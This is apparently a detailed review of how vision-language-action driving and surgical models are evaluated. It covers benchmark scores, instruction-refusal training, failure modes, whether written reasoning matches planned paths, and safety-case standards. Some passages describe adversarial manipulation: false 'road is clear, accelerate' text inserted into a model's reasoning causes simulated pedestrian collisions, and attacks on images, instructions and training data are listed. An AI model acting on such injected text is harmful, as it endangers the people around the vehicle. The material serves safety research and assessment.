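AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and renders new camera images as the car moves. Its main score is the average distance, in kilometres, between events in which the car leaves the drivable area or comes too close to another road user. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA ran 75 difficult 20-second scenes in which all other traffic followed its recorded path. The model with explanations left the drivable area in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for a version without them. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%. The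 abstract reports this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one scene in 75, and the margins of error were two to three percentage points.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 routes of about 150 metres each in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Under CARLA's standard rules, hitting another vehicle multiplies the factor by 0.6, so a car that crashes into one and then finishes the route still scores 60. The success rate is stricter and counts only routes finished in time without an infraction. SimLingo had a driving score of 85 but a success rate of 67%, so it failed about 72 of the 220 routes.

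NAVSIM uses recordings of real traffic. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, give the formula for its score:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. A zero on either makes the whole score zero. EP measures progress, C comfort, and TTC whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, which is the time until impact if all road users kept their current speed and direction.

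The formula's weights could give a near miss and a cautious wait the same score. A car that pulls out dangerously close to an oncoming vehicle, but just avoids it, could earn full marks for progress and comfort and none for time to collision, which gives 7/12, or 0.58. A car that waits earns full marks for time to collision and comfort, so it also scores 0.58 if waiting counts as no progress.

NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The policy plans once from a recorded moment, and a simulator then drives the planned path for four seconds while other traffic follows the recording. The policy never replans based on the results of its first plan.

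### How far open-loop scores carry over

Models with similar displacement errors can drive very differently. *Alpamayo-R1* compared generating the path by flow matching with generating it as a series of tokens. Flow matching reduced the displacement error by only 5%, but in AlpaSim it roughly doubled the distance between at-fault events, from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres.

A model that does well on a task in open-loop tests can fail at it completely when it has to drive. When Renz and colleagues gave SimLingo lane-change instructions and checked only its predicted path, it succeeded 83% of the time. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had it carry out such instructions in the CARLA simulator, on roads with no other traffic and every light green, and it completed none of the lane changes.

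In its newest results, NVIDIA reports a minADE₆ of 0.911 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super on 1,434 difficult samples, against 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, a model less than a third of its size. Over 913 scenes in AlpaSim, the larger model averaged 1.50 kilometres between events and the smaller one 1.37, with overlapping margins of error. The extra parameters may have helped, but these figures don't establish that. The AlpaSim scenes deliberately concentrate on rare and difficult situations, so an event every 1.5 kilometres is less alarming than it would be in ordinary traffic.

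### Training a model to question its instructions

A safe policy must sometimes refuse an instruction, such as "overtake the van" when a car is coming. In a modular system, a rule-based planner checks whether an instruction is safe, but a VLA model has to learn from data when to refuse.

Xie and colleagues trained SafeDriveVLA to decide whether and how to follow a navigation instruction. They labelled each training frame according to how the expert driver, a computer program, handled the instruction: "strict" if it carried it out at once, "cautious" if it carried it out while yielding to others, and "fallback" if it overrode it. They also trained a world model that predicts, before each plan, what the next 2.5 seconds would look like if the car simply obeyed. The policy receives this prediction and the camera image, then outputs one of the three labels, followed by the car's movements.

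The main safety test used 150 CARLA routes on which an unsafe instruction arrived at a critical moment. On one route, the instruction was to stay in lane and hold a steady speed, but an obstacle blocked the lane. SafeDriveVLA switched to fallback, braked from 10.7 to 3.4 metres a second and steered around the obstacle. The last column below comes from the separate test on roads without traffic, where every instruction was safe to follow.

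| Model | Driving score, unsafe instructions | Collisions | Traffic violations | Safe instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo with a safety prompt | 72.8 | 60 | 61 | 56% |
| SafeDriveVLA's network without the additions | 79.2 | 46 | 47 | 55% |
| With the three labels | 87.3 | 40 | 10 | 60% |
| With the labels and the world model | 85.9 | 38 | 9 | 83% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that their model had 38 collisions, compared with SimLingo's 60. But their network had only 46 before the new training, so the training accounts for eight of the 22 avoided collisions. It had a much larger effect on traffic violations, nearly all of it from the labels. The world model mainly helped the car follow far more of the safe instructions. This matters because a car that ignored every instruction would also look safe in the first test.

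SafeDriveVLA still had 38 collisions in 150 short routes. Its speed differed from the instructed speed by an average of 4.3 metres a second (about 15 kilometres an hour), partly because its world model predicts futures without using the requested speed. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong and that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

On the ordinary Bench2Drive routes, SafeDriveVLA improved modestly on SimLingo, with a driving score of 88.16 compared with 85.07 and a success rate of 68.64% compared with 67.27%. The model in *VECTOR-Drive* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did slightly better by processing language and motion in separate parts of the network. It reached 88.91 and 71.82%, but still failed 62 of the 220 routes.

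### Training on corrected failures

Human demonstrations contain few mistakes to learn from, so in *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes made by the model itself. They ran a trained four-billion-parameter policy on its training scenes and used a simulator to find every path that caused a collision or left the road.

For each failure, the software recorded what went wrong, such as when the collision happened and with which object. It then searched a bank of human trajectories for one that was close to the failed path but safe in the same scene. If the policy had clipped a van, the correction might be the same manoeuvre with more space around the van. The policy then trained on both the diagnosis and the correction.

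The last stage used reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries out paths and receives a reward for each. An unsafe path scored between 0 and 1, depending on how badly and how soon it failed. A safe path scored between 2 and 2.75, and only safe paths received any reward for progress, so a quick but dangerous pass could never score higher than waiting safely.

The table gives the NAVSIM results, with the human driver's figures from Yang and colleagues. Higher is better in every column.

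| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Safe time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Plus corrected failures | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Plus reward equal to the NAVSIM score | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Plus safety-first reward instead | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
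| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The overall score rose by four points, but the collision figure barely changed. Most of the gain came from faster progress and staying on the road. When Sun, Luo and colleagues used the NAVSIM score as the reward, the score rose by 2.5 points but collisions became more common. A developer who looked only at the total score would have mistaken this for a clear improvement.

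The final policy makes almost as much progress as the human driver, so nearly all of the remaining gap is in safety. Its 1.3% shortfall on collisions corresponds to roughly 160 at-fault crashes across the 12,146 recorded moments in NAVSIM's test set. In each case, an ordinary human driver got through the same four seconds without an at-fault crash.

### From simulation to public roads

The main results come from very different kinds of test:

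| System | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Open-loop, 1,434 recorded samples | Best of six paths 0.911 metres from the recording |
| RefineDrive | NAVSIM: one plan, simulated for four seconds | Score of 91.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Closed-loop simulation, 913 scenes | 1.50 kilometres between events |
| SimLingo | Closed-loop simulation, 220 routes | 67% of routes succeeded |
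| SafeDriveVLA | Closed-loop simulation, 220 routes | 69% of routes succeeded |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Real city streets | No human intervention; distance not reported |

The road test is the most realistic but the least informative. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, a test car handled complex urban situations without human intervention, including a stop at a red light followed by a turn. The paper doesn't give the distance or the number of trips, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. A model that crashed every thousand kilometres, far more often than a human driver, could still complete a few drives smoothly.

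NVIDIA also expects customers' cars to use smaller models than the published Alpamayo ones. *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA's overview of the family, updated in August, describes the published models as teachers that run in the cloud. Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 70 gigabytes of memory in NVIDIA's test, more than the 64 in the company's in-car computer. Developers are meant to train a student model to imitate the teacher, then install the student in the car. The student could behave differently from its teacher in the rare situations that matter most, so it would need its own tests. NVIDIA also states that anyone who builds the model into a vehicle must validate it further before deployment.

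NVIDIA expects the first production cars with these student models in late 2026 or early 2027. Xie and colleagues write that the Mercedes-Benz CLA will use Alpamayo, but NVIDIA's overview lists Mercedes-Benz only as a partner for its wider DRIVE platform. The overview names Lucid, JLR and Uber among the organisations interested in Alpamayo, and it distinguishes interest from confirmed deployment.

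The clearest commercial case is Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker that has put a VLA model into customers' cars, according to Xie and colleagues. Li Auto introduced it in 2025 as driver assistance, so the driver must supervise throughout, as at SAE level 2. Its use on the road is therefore evidence about the model combined with an attentive driver, not about the model alone.

Other cars use learned driving software that may not be a VLA model. "End to end" means only that one trained system handles everything from sensor input to movement. UniAD and TransFuser, two research systems often used as baselines on NAVSIM, work this way without a language model. Tesla has described its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which also requires an attentive driver, as end to end since 2024. That description alone doesn't show whether the software uses a pretrained vision-language backbone or can follow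 instructions in words, so its mileage can't count as evidence for VLA models.

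## How do these models fail, and does their written reasoning show it?

Many driving models write an explanation before they plan a path. An assessor could use this text to trace the cause of a failure, or even catch one early, but only if it reflects how the model chose the path. Experiments in 2026 found that the explanations partly reflect this in some models and hardly at all in others.

### Types of failure

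*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists five reasons VLA models pose harder safety problems than chatbots. VLA models' mistakes have physical consequences, attackers can reach the models through several kinds of input, safety checks must run in very little time, errors build up over many steps, and nobody may have vetted all the training data. The survey overstates what the models can do. It says they can adapt to new objects and environments, citing general-purpose models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, but OpenVLA almost never picked up a needle in a simulated abdomen, even after further training on surgical tasks.

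A model can misperceive objects or hallucinate them. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in the CARLA simulator. On an empty residential road, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it failed to finish the route in any of its four runs. ORION, a research model trained on CARLA data, often mentioned a nearby red light but got its colour right only 54% of the time. Surgical models also have trouble telling objects apart. In the simulated tasks of Sun and colleagues, $\pi_0$ usually picked up gauze that lay alone but never did when other objects lay nearby. Training on cluttered scenes did not necessarily help, since OpenVLA found gauze among other objects more often when trained only on uncluttered scenes.

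Unfamiliar conditions cause failures even when the task stays the same. GR00T-H, for example, succeeded much less often at a needle task on animal tissue than on a suture pad. For a car, the unfamiliar condition might be fog or a noisy camera.

Small errors build up because each movement changes what the model sees next. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, studied this on a two-armed robot working on soft artificial tissue. If the tissue slips partway through an action chunk, the robot carries on with movements meant for the old position. Their method generates each chunk twice from slightly different random noise, stops at the first step where the two versions diverge too far, and plans again from new images. With this method, the robot reached, lifted and cut out a marked spot of tissue in 16 of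 20 attempts, up from 11. Successful needle sequences rose only from 11 to 12, which could easily be chance.

Errors also accumulate in driving. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted a false report of a car ahead into Alpamayo 1.5's explanations. The false report shortened the distance covered in the first two seconds of a single plan by about 0.4 metres, but after 5.9 seconds of simulated driving, the car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

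A correct response can also come too late. NVIDIA reported that Alpamayo R1 took 99 milliseconds to compute each plan, but in *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) it took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. A measured response time therefore applies only to the software and hardware used in the test. In 8 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 100 metres. Delay is also a problem in surgery, where GASv2 made only about one decision a second.

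Ambiguous or unsafe instructions also cause failures. SafeDriveVLA had collisions on routes with unsafe instructions, and $\pi_{0.5}$ had trouble when "lift" replaced "pick up". OpenVLA handled that rewording much better and even picked up gauze more often, so assessors would need to test each model's sensitivity to wording separately.

A model's text can also contradict its movement. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a simulated run by the driving model MindDrive. In five frames, the model's text gave a slow or moderate speed while its planned path accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of those frames. No one has run a comparable test on surgical models, but SRT-H would fail this way if its upper policy wrote "move the left gripper closer to me" and its lower policy moved the gripper elsewhere.

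Finally, someone could deliberately manipulate the inputs. Li and colleagues describe attacks on images, instructions, joint measurements and training data. A driving model might misread an altered road sign, and a surgical model trained on data from many hospitals might learn from a corrupted recording. *ReasonBreak* (2026) adds that written reasoning may be another weak point, because it feeds into the planned path.

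### Alpamayo R1 with degraded camera images

Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA tested how poor images affect Alpamayo R1. They took 1,996 recorded driving clips and corrupted each in eight ways: random noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, light fog (visibility of about 500 metres) and dense fog (about 100 metres). Including the clean clips, this made about 18,000 trials. They used the same random seed for the clean and corrupted versions of each clip, so any difference in the output came from the images.

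The researchers applied a strict rule, counting an explanation as changed if even one word differed. But by their count, 98.9% of the changed explanations involved a different action word or object. In one case, an instruction to keep distance from the vehicle ahead became an instruction to keep the lane, and the stated reason was that nothing needed attention.

The explanation changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 corrupted trials. In those trials, the path deviated from the clean-image path by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

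These distances are easy to misread. The study defines deviation as the norm of the difference between two whole trajectories. With $p_i$ and $p'_i$ the waypoints planned from the clean and corrupted images,

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{64} \lVert p_i - p'_i \rVert^2}.$$

Dividing $D$ by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between matching waypoints, which is about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. The ratio is still roughly five to one, and 2.7 metres can matter a great deal on a narrow street. But Priyadershi and Frtunikj also treat any $D$ above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. By their definition, a $D$ of 5 metres can mean a gap of only about 0.6 metres at each waypoint.

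| Corruption | Increase in error against the recording | Explanations changed | Path deviation above 5 m | Correlation across clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.64 |
| Noise, strength 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.50 |
| Noise, strength 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.44 |
| Noise, strength 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.38 |
| Darkening | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.48 |
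| Brightening | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.56 |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.64 |
| Dense fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.50 |

Some of the changed paths may have been as reasonable as the originals. The strongest noise moved most paths past the 5-metre threshold, but it raised the average displacement error against the human driver's recording only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. The study was open-loop, so it could not measure collisions or show how errors would accumulate once the car acted on them. It also added noise to each frame independently, whereas a dirty lens or real fog affects successive frames in similar ways.

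Error rose most in clips where the car had to obey a stop signal (up to 0.36 metres) or follow another vehicle (0.34 metres). Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that the model is most fragile where it normally does best, because they give following the lowest error on clean images, 1.75 metres. But their follow-up, *When and How Severely* (2026), lists lower clean-image errors for lane keeping (1.31 metres) and passing (1.54 metres), using the same model and number of clips.

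Six standard filters for cleaning up the images beforehand produced no statistically significant improvement on average. They reduced the deviation where it was large but increased it where it was small, so a car that always applied them might do worse in ordinary conditions.

### Why 0.99 says less than 0.53

*Lost in Fog* reports two correlations between changed explanations and path deviation. Across the eight types of corruption, the correlation between the share of explanations that changed and the average deviation over all 1,996 clips is 0.99. Across individual trials, the correlation is 0.53.

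Averaging over clips for each type of corruption can produce a near-perfect correlation between changed explanations and shifted paths, even when a changed explanation doesn't help predict whether the path shifted in a particular clip. Suppose noise changes the explanation in a random half of the clips and shifts the path in an independently chosen half, and fog does each to an independently chosen fifth. On a plot of the two rates, both corruptions fall on the same straight line, as does any other corruption that affects explanations and paths equally often. But within the noisy clips, a path is just as likely to shift whether or not its explanation changed.

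The 0.99 correlation therefore mainly shows that harsher corruption disturbs both outputs more. It could help a developer rank types of corruption, although eight points are very few. A passenger needs to know whether a particular explanation reveals anything about the path it accompanies, so the 0.53 correlation is the relevant figure. Squaring it shows that whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in path deviation.

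This association is real but loose. In 35% of the deviations above 5 metres, the explanation was word-for-word the same. The link also weakened as the images got worse. Under the strongest noise, paths with unchanged explanations deviated by 8.6 metres on average, more than double the overall average for unchanged explanations. The researchers could also compare each corrupted run with a clean one, whereas a car driving through fog has no clean run for comparison.

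The model's wording didn't reveal the problem either, since it described the lane ahead as clear with about the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the language part of the model falls back on common phrases from its training when the images are poor.

### Editing the text to see whether the path follows

Bad images can disturb the explanation and the path separately, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that their main result is correlational. When they switched off the model's explanations, its average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. This suggests that writing the text helps, but it does not show that the content matters, because the model also lost the extra computation that comes with writing. Testing the content requires changing the text while keeping the images the same.

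In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the explanations that four driving models wrote, then had each model plan a path from the edited version. In one edit they deleted the text, and in another they changed the decision, for example from nudging right to nudging left. Because a model may react to any new wording, they also tested paraphrases and subtracted their effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

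| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

The figures are average shifts along the path. Removing the text shifted the paths of ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to meaning, but rewriting the decision moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling. That may be a little harsh, because nudging left instead of right should shift a car's path much less than driving blind would. Rewriting the decision also moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2.1 metres, which is substantial.

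Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ORION, whose text evidently influences its path, but not through its meaning. They took an explanation that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION predicted it would travel in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the explanation's words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet of the three models they tested, ORION had the best agreement between stated intention and movement, probably because both outputs respond to the same images.

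With Alpamayo 1.5, false warnings of a pedestrian or a car made the simulated car slow down, as their meaning would suggest. The researchers then placed an obstacle on the road and inserted text with a false claim that the road was clear and an instruction to accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. Without the false text, it stopped every time. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

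Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on real footage, so CARLA's artificial images were probably harder for it to interpret and made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effects they measured as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real footage and found a smaller effect in the same direction. The two studies are compatible. Alpamayo 1.5's text affects its path, but the images usually matter more.

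Manalu and colleagues also found that when Alpamayo 1.5's explanation mentioned moving left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, tested on a different dataset, the path matched the explanation in 187 of 202. But when the road bends, the side on which a path ends may not show which way the car moved within its lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows a path that ended 6.6 metres to the right because the road curved right, although the car had moved left within its lane, as its explanation stated. Some of Alpamayo 1.5's 84 apparent contradictions may have the same cause.

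Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the images, such as a parked truck that the model had given as its reason for moving over. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, which suggests that they depend on the scene. But the new paths did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new explanations.

### Training the path to follow the stated decision

*Commit2Drive* tries to make the written decision binding. Its decisions concern speed only: stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate, each with a target such as a stopping distance or final speed. A fixed rule, $\Phi$, reads the corresponding decision from any three-second path. A path counts as stopping if its final speed is below 0.5 metres a second, and as slowing or accelerating if its speed changes by more than 1 metre a second. Otherwise it counts as keeping speed. The say-do gap is the share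 of the $N$ frames in which the path $a_t$ does not match the stated decision $d_t$:

$$\text{say-do gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(a_t) \neq d_t\big].$$

For MindDrive, the gap between text and path was 83.5% in closed-loop driving. Part of this may come from translating MindDrive's vocabulary into the four decisions. The gap was 19.8% when the comparison covered only whether the car was yielding, by stopping or slowing. In a separate open-loop test on recorded frames, where both outputs could be compared with the expert's driving, the text was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and the path in 13%, so a mismatch does not always mean the car is about to do something dangerous.

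Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to training data. An ordinary dataset pairs each scene with one decision and one path, so a model can learn to produce both from the images without learning to connect them. They therefore used software to create versions of each scene that kept the expert's route but had the car stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. The software discarded versions in which the car would hit another road user or break certain traffic rules. The planner then had to learn a different path for each remaining decision in the same scene, so it had to use the decision to determine which path to produce.

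The resulting model had a say-do gap of 1.8% on ten simulated routes. When the researchers forced a different decision on it, its path matched that decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The alternative paths mattered most. In a version trained by imitation alone, removing them raised the gap from 2.0% to 25.0%.

This is strong evidence that training can make a car's path follow its stated decision, though a car that accelerates as stated can still hit someone. The training improved driving much less than it improved consistency. Commit2Drive successfully completed 55.9% of the 220 Bench2Drive routes and failed 97, while MindDrive completed 46.6% on the same computer.

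The method does not cover steering, so it could not check a decision to pull out around the parked van. Zhang and colleagues also note that the consistency is learned and not guaranteed. The car's movement still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the model replans constantly and a later decision can replace an earlier one before the car has carried it out. After a crash, an investigator could find a logged decision that matched the plan at that moment but not what the car did next.

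### Written reasoning as safety evidence

The best argument for using written reasoning is that people can check it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum examined 150 explanations by Alpamayo 1.5 and judged 50 of them unreliable. In 43 of the 50, the text misdescribed the scene or contained a claim that the images did not support, such as placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. These mistakes would have been harder to spot in a list of waypoints. The explanations were weakest for lane changes, the kind of judgement needed to pass a parked van. Only 16 of 42 were reliable in those cases, compared with 61 of 75 for lane keeping.

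A mismatch between the written reasoning and the planned path may also warn of danger. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose the examples for variety, so the rates may not hold in ordinary driving, but the association is strong enough to justify testing whether a mismatch could serve as a runtime alarm.

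*Lost in Fog* makes the bolder claim that explanations can change before the path visibly worsens, but its results don't show that the text gives advance warning. For all eight types of corruption, large path deviations were more common than changed explanations. The paper's example is darkness, which changed 39% of explanations and added only 0.05 metres to the average error, but it also moved 52% of the paths past the 5-metre threshold.

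A model's written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. A model can write text that fits both the scene and the path while computing the path in some other way, so this consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it. They compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that paths often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

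How faithful a model's reasoning is seems to depend partly on what its training rewards. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at accuracy generally made the reasoning of vision-language models less faithful. Foutter and colleagues instead rewarded a driving model for explanations that fitted the scene and were consistent from step to step. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over a leading alternative, and the model responded 1.6 times as well to rare, artificially edited scenes. The measure still checks consistency, so it has the same logical limit.

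Even perfectly faithful reasoning would carry a risk. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the text controls the car's path, an error in the text can cause a crash, as it did with the pedestrians. Giving the text little influence makes the car safer from such errors but also makes the explanation a poor guide to its behaviour.

Written reasoning is more useful to an assessor for finding faults than for ruling them out. An explanation that misdescribes the road or contradicts the path is good evidence of a problem, but one that matches is much weaker evidence of safety. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths that Yu, Feng and Elbaum collected from hazardous scenes, five matched their explanations. A developer who wants to rely on the text would first have to show, by editing it, that the particular model's path changes with its meaning.

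Surgical researchers could run the same kind of test on SRT-H by replacing its written instructions and measuring whether the grippers' movements match the new ones. Even if they do, the instructions would still leave out much of what matters to the patient. For example, an instruction to lift the tissue doesn't show how hard the gripper is pulling.

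## How would a safety case for such a policy be argued?

A safety case for a vision-language-action policy has to combine test results with facts about the hardware, the conditions of use and the people who supervise, because no single test or written explanation can show that the policy is acceptably safe. It sets out how this evidence supports a conclusion, so that someone outside the project can check the reasoning. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the conclusion applies only to a particular use in a specified environment. A safety case for lifting a gallbladder would therefore not cover lifting a loop of bowel.

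### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car does not start to pass a parked van unless it has room to return to its lane". The argument is the reasoning for why a larger claim would be true if several smaller ones were. Evidence, such as a test report or a design analysis, supports the smallest claims. Assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the rest to apply, for example that the cameras are clean or a driver is watching. If an assumption fails, the evidence may still be accurate, but it no longer supports the claim.

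The developer of a modular car can divide the claim about the van by software module and test each module separately, but a VLA developer has to divide it by situation or hazard and test the whole policy each time.

Hazard analysis determines which claims the safety case needs. Carmakers normally use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts list what the system should do, work out how each function could fail, and consider each failure in different driving situations. They rate each dangerous combination by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. They set a safety goal for each of the worst combinations, such as never entering the oncoming lane without room to return, and the carmaker must argue in the safety case that the car meets it. If the analysts overlook a hazard, the case will contain no claim about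 it and nobody will collect evidence on it.

### Standards for cars

Traditional safety standards assign each function an integrity level based on its risk, then prescribe measures for that level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that these rules don't provide for machine learning in safety-relevant functions. It proposes that developers instead argue, case by case, that the measures they chose are sufficient. Car standards have partly moved in this direction.

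ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. The standard applies if a memory fault corrupts a steering command, but it offers little help if the hardware works and the model pulls out because it misjudged a gap. The 2018 edition is still current, but on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a new draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management.

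ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Developers must reduce the risk from known situations in which the limits of a sensor or algorithm, or foreseeable misuse, could hurt someone, and they must search for unknown ones. Most of the failures that researchers have found in driving VLA models fall under this standard, including Alpamayo 1.5's imaginary speed bumps and ORION's mistakes about the colour of traffic lights.

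*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers these two standards insufficient for SAE levels 3 to 5 and recommends adding newer ones.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses unsafe behaviour in production vehicles that results from inadequate AI outputs. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI function, check that the data are good and complete enough, design the system to contain failures, and gather evidence for an assurance argument. The specification does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

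BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example with an object detector. A detector is an easier case than a driving policy because people can label the objects in an image and count how many it misses, whereas there is no single correct path around a parked van to label.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, March 2023), sets requirements for the safety case itself. It is written for vehicles that operate without human supervision, and it excludes risks that depend on a driver's vigilance or ability to take over. Li Auto's VLA model requires a supervising driver, so it falls largely outside the standard. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, which could include a passenger ordering a dangerous manoeuvre. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

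### Standards for surgical robots

ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, governs risk management for all medical devices. The maker identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risks, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale. For reducing a risk, the standard ranks safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. For the tissue-lifting robot, a gripper that cannot pull too hard would therefore be better than an instruction telling the surgeon to watch for tearing.

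IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning and requirements to testing, release and maintenance. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by the harm it could contribute to, with C for death or serious injury. When classifying software, the maker must assume that it will fail, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers. A policy that moves a gripper inside a patient would probably be in class C unless something outside the software limited the harm.

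The standard also calls for a detailed design of every software unit, meaning every component that the maker does not break down further. A VLA network is hard to break down, and describing its layers and training data would not explain why the gripper pulls to the left.

The version of IEC 62304 in force dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the second edition might not appear until 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that replaces the three classes with two levels.

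IEC 80601-2-77 is specific to surgical robots, and Chinzei's *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019) presents it as the first international standard for them. The standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), sets requirements for basic safety and for essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. An amended edition followed in November 2023, and the IEC (2019) catalogue entry now lists the standard for revision. Both editions are older than SRT-H and GR00T-H. According to the introduction to the German version, VDE's *Particular requirements for the basic safety and essential performance* (2022), the scientific basis for using medical robots safely was still growing when the committee wrote the standard.

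### RAISE and instructions in ordinary language

Yu and colleagues argue that earlier safety-case methods for learned driving systems did not address hazards from users' instructions. Their method, RAISE, extends hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to cover instructions and turns the results into reusable arguments. They tried it on the driving model SimLingo.

The analysis starts with five functions, including processing camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. It then lists nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and changing lanes. The analysts work out what would happen in each situation if a function failed. For example, if the car is behind the van and fails to reject a passenger's instruction to pull out, it could drive into oncoming traffic.

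RAISE also adds "safe events" to the analysis. A safe event records what should happen when an instruction is appropriate, such as passing the van when the oncoming lane is clear. Ordinary HARA considers only dangerous outcomes, so a car that refused every instruction could look very good in that analysis.

The results go into two argument patterns, which are templates to be filled in for a particular system. The Reject Instruction pattern divides the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions into one claim per situation. The Accept Adequate Instructions pattern does the same for the claim that the car accepts safe instructions. In the SimLingo case, both patterns support a top claim that the model is "sufficiently safe to use". The stated context is the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

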